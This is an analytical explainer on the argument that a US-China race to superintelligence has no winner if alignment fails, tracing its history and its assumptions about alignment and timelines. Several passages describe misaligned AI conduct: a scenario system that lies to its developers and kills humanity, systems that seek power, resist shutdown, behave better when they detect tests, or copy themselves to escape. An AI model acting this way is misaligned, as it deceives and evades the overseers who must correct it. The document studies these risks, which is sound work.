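# The argument that a race to superintelligent AI has no winner if alignment fails

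## What the argument claims

The no-winner argument concerns the contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Its proponents hold that a state that builds such AI first but cannot control it loses along with everyone else. The argument's best-known slogan is "suicide race", which Max Tegmark (2023), president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, used in an essay on AI.

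AI 2027, a scenario that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how the United States could build a superintelligent system a few months before China and fail to control it. The leading American project, a fictional company named OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research until the agents do most of the work. Its staff then discover that their system has been lying to them about research that might expose its real aims. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, China is close behind, and the people who must decide whether to slow down would risk losing power if they did. In one of the two endings, they press on. The government spreads the system through the military and the civil service and lets it direct a rapid build-up of robots. Once there are enough robots that the system no longer needs people, it releases a bioweapon that kills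 everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it first. The scenario's dates were a forecast, and the argument does not depend on them.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Writers tend to treat AGI and superintelligence together because an AI that can do anything a good researcher can do could also do AI research,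 which might make the step from AGI to superintelligence short.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations it was not trained on. This is difficult because developers do not write goals into a modern system directly. They reward it for behaving as they want, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues explain. A system that performs well throughout training may therefore turn out to have a different goal once it is deployed. Such a system could do harm without being hostile, for example by using up resources that people need.

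Misalignment matters most when it leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a case as loss of control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This can happen because a system actively undermines the measures meant to restrain it, or because people gradually hand over decisions. In the OpenBrain scenario, the system undermines its restraints while the government hands over decisions. Loss of control has not happened yet. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the evidence so far concerns particular capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, and does not show that current systems could fully cause it.

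The prize in the race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant the ability to dominate the world. They add the condition that some person or group must remain in control of the AI. A government that loses control of its superintelligence therefore does not have a decisive strategic advantage, even though it built the system.

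### The premises

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. A state that races to superintelligence will probably build a system it cannot control.
2. Loss of control harms the state that built the system as much as it harms its rivals.
3. For the builder, that outcome is worse than coming second, and worse than nobody building superintelligence at all.
4. So the race has no winner.

The second premise has the firmest support, and much of it comes from the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the belief of race advocates that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any military on earth, including those of nuclear powers. A system able to defeat China's forces could also defeat America's, so anyone who expects such a large advantage from superintelligence must also expect an equally large danger from losing control of it. A sceptic can doubt that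 superintelligence would be so powerful, but that doubt also removes most of the reason to hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a "public cost" for this reason, and contrasts it with the threat from nuclear weapons.

The third premise ranks catastrophe as worse than either coming second or a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Hardly anyone would prefer catastrophe to a world without superintelligence, but people disagree about whether it is worse than coming second. In the account of state behaviour that Katzke and Futerman use, a state treats both human extinction and being at the total mercy of an adversary as worst cases. If the two are equally bad, catastrophe is no worse than coming second, and a state that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway may find the gamble reasonable. Some politicians seem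 to go further. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, reports in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) that the US senator Ted Cruz would rather die and be turned into American paperclips than Chinese ones. (The paperclips allude to a stock example of a misaligned AI that converts everything into them.) The usual answer is that subordination to a rival is terrible but leaves people alive, whereas the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence could be worldwide and permanent. Roussel and colleagues accordingly allow for a loss greater than anything a state could gain by winning.

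The remaining premise is the first, a prediction about engineering under pressure. It needs evidence more than the others do, and most disagreement about the argument is about this premise.

"No winner" is a claim about what the contestants would get, so the fact that states or companies are hurrying is no objection to it. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that in an ordinary arms race one side can at least in theory pull ahead and win, whereas here "the winner may be advanced AI itself". *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates the same point with several cities straining to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the neighbours' hard pulling is no evidence of which.

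### The conditional and the strong version

People use "the no-winner argument" for two different claims. The conditional version is that nobody wins if alignment fails. The strong version is that racing will make alignment fail.

The conditional version is close to true by definition. If a system can overpower every military, its aims conflict with people's, and nobody can stop it, then its builder has not won anything. The definitions do not rule out every exception, though. The 2026 study *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

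Some philosophers also think that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good values by itself. But Rendall and colleagues point out that others dispute this, and that a system might recognise good values and still not act on them.

The conditional version is nearly certain, but it gives a government little guidance. It is true whether the chance of failure is nine in ten or one in a thousand, so a state that trusts its engineers can accept it and still race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took roughly this position before a US House committee in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he said that the United States can win the race to build "powerful AI", his term for systems well beyond those of the time. He called winning necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right".

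The strong version does imply what a government should do, but it needs much more evidence. It is stated most plainly in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), a reply to a congressional commission that had proposed acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Tegmark wrote that a competitive race would leave "no opportunity" to solve the problems of control and alignment, and that an uncontrollable intelligence was the "almost inevitable" result. This depends on two empirical claims, that alignment is hard enough to need a long time and that competition would take that time away. Tegmark bases the first on agreement among leading experts. But Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided over how hard a superintelligence would be to control, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, write that no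 scenario of this kind is a foregone conclusion.

Many critics of racing take a position in between, that a race makes failure more likely but not certain. This is easier to defend, but it changes the conclusion. Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a race would usually end with somebody in control of a superintelligence, and so with a winner. Critics can still argue that the risk is not worth taking, but that depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

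The versions are easy to confuse because most people who argue for one also believe the other, and because a slogan such as "suicide race" leaves out the "if". In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, Torres (2019) moves in two sentences from the danger of failing to solve the control problem to the folly of an arms race. The link is the premise that a race "would almost certainly compromise safety precautions", which the strong version has to prove but which Torres states only in a subordinate clause. Even careful writers such as Katzke and Futerman mix the two. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet end the same discussion by concluding that its probability is high if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. The confusion also misleads critics, because good news about alignment counts against the strong version but not the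 conditional one.

### What the argument does not claim

One can accept the argument without thinking that all competition in AI is futile. At the hearing where Clark testified, Mark Beall (2025), a former AI policy official, told the committee that the United States is in two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance and the economic and military advantages that come with it. Beall wants the United States to win that race through faster adoption and less regulation. The second is for superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". Tegmark makes a similar distinction, urging the United States to compete in "Tool AI" for industry, science, healthcare and defence.

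Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian uses of AI, but the distinction is less clear in practice. The coding agents that companies sell to ordinary customers also help to build the next generation of models, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stages of AI improving itself. A firm competing for software customers may therefore be moving towards superintelligence whether or not its government has decided to race. The US administration has further blurred the distinction by using "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI since September 2026.

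The argument allows that a rival's lead can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken as the first of three dangers in a race, ahead of war and loss of control, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an opposing state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat. If a rival wins the race and then loses control of its AI, the state that held back still suffers the catastrophe.

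It follows that one state may achieve little by stopping alone, and most proponents do not ask for that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if its opponent were certain to race regardless; they think no opponent is that committed to racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led jointly by the United States and China, with verification because neither trusts the other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the same two countries. An exception is possible in theory. In the model that Roussel and colleagues built, a state that considers catastrophe bad enough does better to pause even while its rival races.

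### Three ways a race can end

Roussel and colleagues reduce the possible results for each state to three. In a safe win, the state builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and gains supremacy. In a safe loss, its rival achieves all of this, but the state is safe from an uncontrolled system and may share some of the benefits. In a catastrophe, safety fails and the outcome is ruinous for all. They treat pausing as a choice that states make on the way to one of these results, so they do not count a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as a fourth.

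The scheme makes it easier to state the third premise, that catastrophe is worse for the builder than a safe loss. It also relies on the unstated assumption that any failure of control ruins everyone, which is not what happens in the other ending of AI 2027. In that ending, the Americans slow down, bring in outside researchers and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker than the American one, and the United States gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The United States therefore wins even though China has lost control of its system. The scenario is fiction, but it illustrates a condition on the second premise. Loss of control harms both sides alike only if no one else has a system strong enough to contain the one that escaped.

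## How the argument took shape, 2013 to 2026

The no-winner argument began as a claim about rival research teams. Later writers extended it to states, then to human survival, and since 2024 its proponents have used it to oppose specific proposals in Washington.

### From teams to states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can gain ground by skimping on safety precautions, but if that causes a disaster, every team loses. The report explained that sensible people could bring this about unintentionally, because each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others, and these cuts can add up to a very high level of danger. It mentioned states only in passing, when it suggested building trust between nations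 as one way to reduce the risk.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the prize from a successful project to a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite it on preventive war, which states have sometimes started because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A prize that large is a reason both to fear a race and to enter one. In a 2026 blog post, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of the pessimists, recalls that the book briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and that Musk then set out to build AGI himself.

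The argument turned to states in 2018, when *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) compared a race for AGI with the nuclear arms race, in which the threat of mutual destruction has kept an unstable peace. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy doubted that such a balance would hold for AGI, even if people stayed in control of it. A hostile state could use its system to work out how to wreck a rival's economy, or to spread code that disabled power grids. They also expected states to cut corners on safety to be first. They proposed that countries build a single AGI together under a United Nations agency, on the model of the International Space Station. Much of their worry, though, was about a race that somebody wins, as they thought it "neither realistic nor prudent" to assume that one state's AGI would benefit humanity.

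In the same month, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished an actual AI race from the rhetoric of one. They held that a race could lead developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely, and that the rhetoric carried its own risks. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together. Their concern about rhetoric also applies to the no-winner argument, because its proponents talk about a race too, and a government that hears about one may decide to develop AI faster.

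Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, brought the idea of self-inflicted harm to a military readership. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he warned that technological superiority is not the same as security. The United States seeks superiority partly to deter attack, but deterrence works by influencing an enemy's decisions, so it does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technologies soon, and may run them with lower safety standards. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the danger, and predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" a number of times.

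Danzig's version is much milder than the later ones. The report covers synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI, and Danzig uses "loss of control" to mean accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, which a country can prepare for and recover from. Danzig accepted that the military would keep seeking superiority, and asked it to plan for failures and to help its opponents keep control of their own systems. This implies that winning the race is riskier than its supporters expect, but not that the race has no winner.

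### From accidents to extinction

Two articles published thirteen days apart in April 2019 show how much the argument depends on the kind of harm a writer has in mind. The first, in Foreign Affairs, argued that the perception of a race, rather than falling behind in one, was the real danger for each country, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems and so endanger themselves as much as their opponents. But it also said there was no need to fear a "robot uprising", because the threat would come from humans.

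Torres, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, feared what the first article dismissed, and warned that an arms race could be fatal "not just to states but for the entire human species". Both articles argue against racing and predict that it would harm the racer. But a country that deploys faulty systems can still come out ahead if its rival's systems are worse. The claim that nobody can win therefore depends on a harm on the scale of the extinction Torres described, which would leave no country better off than its rivals.

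### The slogan

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter turned a body of analysis into a public demand, but the obvious reply was that American laboratories could not stop while China carried on.

"Suicide race" was an answer to that reply. The earliest documented use of the phrase for AI is in a podcast interview that Tegmark recorded a few hours before the institute published the letter. Tegmark said that rapidly building AI systems that are not fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". He thought safety research was not keeping up with development, and that a coordinated pause was the only chance to change that. He believed a pause was possible if public pressure made every country realise that an out-of-control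 system is bad for all of them, because governments would then hold back out of self-interest. The slogan has the weakness that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had identified five years before, since anyone who repeats it also repeats the claim that a race is under way.

In a May 2023 essay in Time, Katja Grace added that the winner might be the AI itself. This goes further than saying that all the contestants lose. The survivors of an ordinary war that ruins both sides can begin to rebuild, but an AI that wins and has its own aims has a reason to stop them, so the loss may be permanent.

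That same month, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed it. The statement did not mention racing, but opponents of a race could now cite a warning signed by leaders of the companies taking part.

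### The exchange of November 2024

The case for racing also became more sophisticated. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete hard for the lead, partly because alignment is difficult. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, which a country level with them could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and would either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that did only tolerable damage. Aschenbrenner had accepted that misalignment was dangerous and still favored racing, so warnings about misalignment were no longer enough to make the case against a race.

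On 12 November 2024 Tegmark spoke at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), he said that whoever gets AGI first will lose control to a "future machine species and ruin it for everyone". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reports that he also quoted the lesson of *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war: "The only winning move is not to play." (Two years after the film, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won.)

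Tegmark also predicted in the talk that neither the United States nor China would let its companies build AGI, because both governments like their power and would lose it if they lost control of AGI. Each would impose national safety standards, as it had for medicines and aircraft. They would then start to worry about North Korea and other countries, and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium treaty lasting until somebody solved the control problem. The prediction depended on both governments believing that AGI would escape their control, not on their trusting each other.

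Within days, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, showed that it did not share this view. Its annual report recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but it treated AGI as something a state could acquire, much as the United States had acquired the atomic bomb.

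Tegmark replied on 20 November. He argued that a race would leave no time to solve alignment and would give governments every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. Critical infrastructure, including nuclear and financial systems, would then have little protection against it. He said that calling AGI a threat to national security was "a remarkable understatement".

Tegmark also argued that, behind the talk of curing disease and reducing poverty, people wanted to race for AGI because of "the false hope that it will grant its creator power". He called the contest with China a "hopium war", from a slang word that combines hope and opium, because he thought each side was deluded in believing it could control what it built. The commission wanted the United States to possess AGI before China did, and Tegmark replied that nobody can possess something they cannot control.

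Tegmark's reply is weaker where it appeals to authority. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, and cited the extinction warning that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed in 2023. That warning supports his view that the risk is serious, but not that control is out of reach. The company heads can hardly have believed control was impossible, since they continued to build more capable systems. The commission may have been overconfident about control, but the warning does not show that Tegmark's near-certainty of failure was better founded.

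Critics of racing had mostly addressed AI developers or the general public, but the exchange meant they now had to persuade people who work in national security. Katzke and Futerman tried to do this a month later by arguing that the assumptions usually used to justify racing also imply that a race would be self-defeating.

### Wider claims and a demand for prohibition

Three publications in 2025 took the argument beyond the original worry about haste. The first was *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre (2025) described the race as one with "an inevitable winner: AI itself". Companies race because they hope to capture a large share of the world economy by automating human work, and states race because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Both expect AGI to give them power,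 but Aguirre thinks it would absorb power instead.

The new point here is that much of the danger remains even if alignment succeeds. An obedient AGI could still concentrate power in a handful of companies, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, or provoke a war with a state that feared being left behind. The case against racing therefore depends less on predicting that alignment will fail, but it also becomes a different argument. If the systems do what their owners want, some people will win at everyone else's expense. That is a good reason to oppose a race, but it does not support the claim that nobody can win one.

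*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in September 2025. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments since before Bostrom's book. He and Soares argue for the strong version, that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everybody, however careful or well-meaning the builder. On this view, it doesn't matter who gets there first, which is the question race advocates care about most. Even a single cautious country with no rivals would fail unless it used the extra time to find a fundamentally better method, so racing is not really the cause of the disaster.

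Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, do not go that far, and Goertzel calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". But the book was easy to grasp, which was an advantage in political debate, and it presented the winner's extinction as the expected outcome.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no time limit.

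The no-winner argument supports only the first condition, that scientists agree a superintelligence would be controllable. If they did agree, the danger of mutual ruin would be gone, and a government worried about nothing else could go ahead. The second condition rests on the democratic principle that people should have a say in a change this large, even when it is safe. The treaty that Tegmark had forecast in Lisbon a year earlier included only the first condition.

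The unusually varied signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their support helped to counter the suspicion that only technologists and activists were worried. The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark overstated the second result when he said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, because people who did not support unregulated development did not necessarily oppose a race.

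Tegmark and Aguirre both belong to the institute that issued the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. This helps explain why the argument spread in such consistent wording, and is also a reason not to count each new appearance as independent support.

### The opinion pages and the scholars

In September 2026 the argument reached a general audience. According to Goertzel, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry, saying that the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, and the White House pushed back. Later that month, world leaders discussed the AI race at the United Nations.

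By 2026, newspapers far from the AI industry were printing the argument's conclusion in headlines. *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (Bangor Daily News, 2026) appeared in Maine on 10 September. In *What if winning the AI race means game over?*, published on Long Island, Dobie (2026) wrote that contestants normally know what they are trying to win, but nobody can say what winning the AI race would mean. If the result may be extinction, he asked, does it matter who brings it about? He compared the race to a 1953 cartoon in which Daffy Duck and a Martian fight over a planet until only a fragment is left, which Daffy proudly claims.

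The same column cites a Politico poll that suggests the argument had not yet persuaded most Americans. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that AI could destroy humanity, but only 43 per cent wanted to slow development to improve safeguards if that meant falling behind China, and 37 per cent did not. Many people evidently accept that the danger is real but still regard falling behind China as a serious loss.

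As the slogan spread, people also began to use it without the reasoning behind it. In *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, written for a Nevada news site, Santomauro (2026) drew on experience in the submarine force and focused mainly on surveillance, autonomous weapons and public accountability. In the text, Santomauro claims only that everyone "can lose" a race without brakes, a much weaker claim than the headline. Torres (2026) returned to the subject in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, complaining that AI companies were deploying extremely dangerous technologies without asking the public for consent.

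Scholars of international relations had started to debate the race a year earlier. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues edited for the US research institute RAND, Miles Brundage warned that unrestrained competition risks disaster, while Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could make relations between states more stable. Another contributor, James Fearon, asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond our ability to conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, nobody could easily have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

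Their own paper, from October 2026, places the no-winner argument within established research on arms races. It distinguishes three dangers. The first is that a state may start a race and lose it, since at most one side can win and that side may not be the United States. The second is war. A race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and it would make the balance of power harder to judge, because AI capabilities cannot be counted the way missiles can. Each side might then enter a crisis believing it would win, or strike early because it feared the balance was about to shift against it.

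Both of these dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third, loss of control, is new to the field. Scholars of international relations usually describe a world of states with no authority above them, which they call anarchy. A state with a decisive lead in AI could replace anarchy with a hierarchy headed by itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that an uncontrolled superintelligence could take that place instead, and they call any analysis that leaves out this possibility "drastically incomplete".

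The three dangers together make a stronger case against racing than the slogan does, because a reader who thinks alignment will probably succeed still has to consider defeat and war. The paper also returns to the concern that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised in 2018. Its authors think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence at all, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

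## What the argument assumes about alignment and timelines

The prediction that a racing state will probably lose control of what it builds depends on two assumptions. One is that current training methods will not reliably give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. The other is that better methods will not be ready in time.

### Why control might fail

The case that alignment is hard starts from the fact that training rewards behaviour, whatever the motive. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, an automatic grader scores what a system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the system learned to run to the right.

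Training can also spread a trait that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simplified simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrelated trait spread during training when it was more common among good actions, and became rarer when it was more common among bad ones. An unwanted motive could spread through a real system in the same way if it tended to accompany successful actions.

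But a model with good motives can also succeed in training. If honest work is the surest way to a high score, training should favour honesty, and developers can try to design tasks where this is true. Many goals fit the rewarded behaviour, but it does not follow that training will produce a bad one.

Testing can reveal a bad goal only if the goal changes how a system behaves during the test. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system that aims only for a high score behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards what its developers want. Capable systems can also often detect tests, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that they behave better when they do. But researchers can also change what a system believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes, or look for signs of its reasoning inside the network. The argument holds only if such methods fail or arrive too late.

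Proponents expect even an unintended goal that is harmless in itself to become dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system that has been switched off can reach very few. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would still have a reason to acquire computers and prevent its own shutdown. Rendall and colleagues note that this reasoning resembles neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power or security whatever their other goals.

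This reasoning works best for open-ended, long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task gains little from seizing a power grid, and may have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. A system with larger goals might still cooperate rather than risk a conflict it could lose. Rendall and colleagues accept that a clash of goals is uncertain, and cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very sure either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

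The last step in the argument is that engineers might not be able to learn from a failure, as they usually do from accidents, if the system is far more capable than its overseers. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They think people could stop it only before it became superintelligent, and compare the hope of controlling it afterwards to small children controlling an adult. If they are right, an alignment method would have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any its designers had been able to test it on.

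This step could fail if capabilities grow gradually. Weaker systems would misbehave first, while people could still shut them down, and developers could correct their methods. How much this helps depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same ways. It also depends on people noticing the problem, and experts disagree about whether they would.

The argument needs every step to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that training produces an unintended goal, and the same chance at each later step that testing misses the goal, that the goal leads the system to seek power, and that nobody can then stop it. The chance of all four is about 41 per cent. If each step is 95 per cent likely, it is about 81 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and there are other routes to loss of control, such as a gradual handover of decisions. Still, anyone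 who says a racing state will *probably* lose control in this way needs to be confident about every step.

Aguirre argues more directly that superhuman AI would be inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. However, people can control some systems whose actions they can't predict. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, but its owner can predict that it will try to win and can switch it off. The program is safe because its goal is known and confined to the board. Aguirre's conclusion therefore also requires that nobody will know how to give a superintelligence a safe goal, though he leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems once people understand the science well enough to do so safely.

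### Why the date matters

Even if alignment is very hard, a race could have a winner as long as somebody solves the problem before superintelligence arrives. For example, if alignment needs ten more years of research at the present rate, a race that takes longer than that to produce superintelligence could still have a winner.

Suppose alignment takes ten years to solve. If superintelligence arrives in three years, a state that wanted to be safe would have to pause for seven years while its rivals caught up. If it arrives in eight years, a state with a two-year lead could pause, finish the alignment research and still be first, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan, but a state level with its rivals could not. If it arrives in fifteen years, the solution is ready five years early, and the race can have a winner, provided the winner uses the solution.

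For any given difficulty of alignment, the no-winner argument is stronger the sooner superintelligence is expected to arrive. Two people who agree about the technical problem can still disagree about whether anyone would win a race, because one expects superintelligence in 2030 and the other in 2045.

The example simplifies the problem. Nobody knows whether alignment needs two years of work, ten or fifty, and there may be no single moment at which it is solved. Some of the research may also be impossible until very advanced systems exist to study. If the last three years of work could begin only a year before superintelligence was due, even the fifteen-year case would end in failure unless developers waited. The example also leaves out any effect of competition on safety work.

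Forecasts of when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In March 2025 Aguirre cited forecasters with good track records who saw an even chance of AGI, by some definition, within two to five years. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, gave a median estimate of three years. Superintelligence would come later, though perhaps not much later.

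### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest was around an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

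If the trend continued, the horizon would be about 270 hours in November 2027, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 2,700 hours a year later, more than a working year. It may not continue. The post from early 2026 predicted a slowdown that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow as fast. METR's November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

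The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, that is little more than four months of progress.

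A bigger uncertainty is how AI performs on work that the time-horizon measure leaves out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Progress is harder to show where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If superintelligence requires good judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, the time-horizon trend may make it look closer than it is.

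OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The 46 per cent figure depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, so it does not mean that AI now does that share of OpenAI's research.

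### When AI does the research

These figures matter for timing because AI that helps with AI research could speed up the development of its successors. If it does, a forecast based on the speed of human researchers would give a date that is too late.

AI has probably begun to speed up AI research somewhat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge the results, and the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its figures for code and experiments might suggest. At Anthropic, AI may be making progress about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America's account of a METR study. That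 estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret it.

Faster research does not necessarily make the problem worse, because AI could speed up alignment research too. The table uses the earlier example, in which alignment needs ten more years of work, but with AI doubling the speed of research from today, either in both fields or only in capability research, the work of making systems more powerful.

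| Arrival of superintelligence without a speed-up | No speed-up | Both fields twice as fast | Only capability research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 years short | 3.5 years short | 8.5 years short |
| 8 years | 2 years short | 1 year short | 6 years short |
| 15 years | 5 years to spare | 2.5 years to spare | 2.5 years short |

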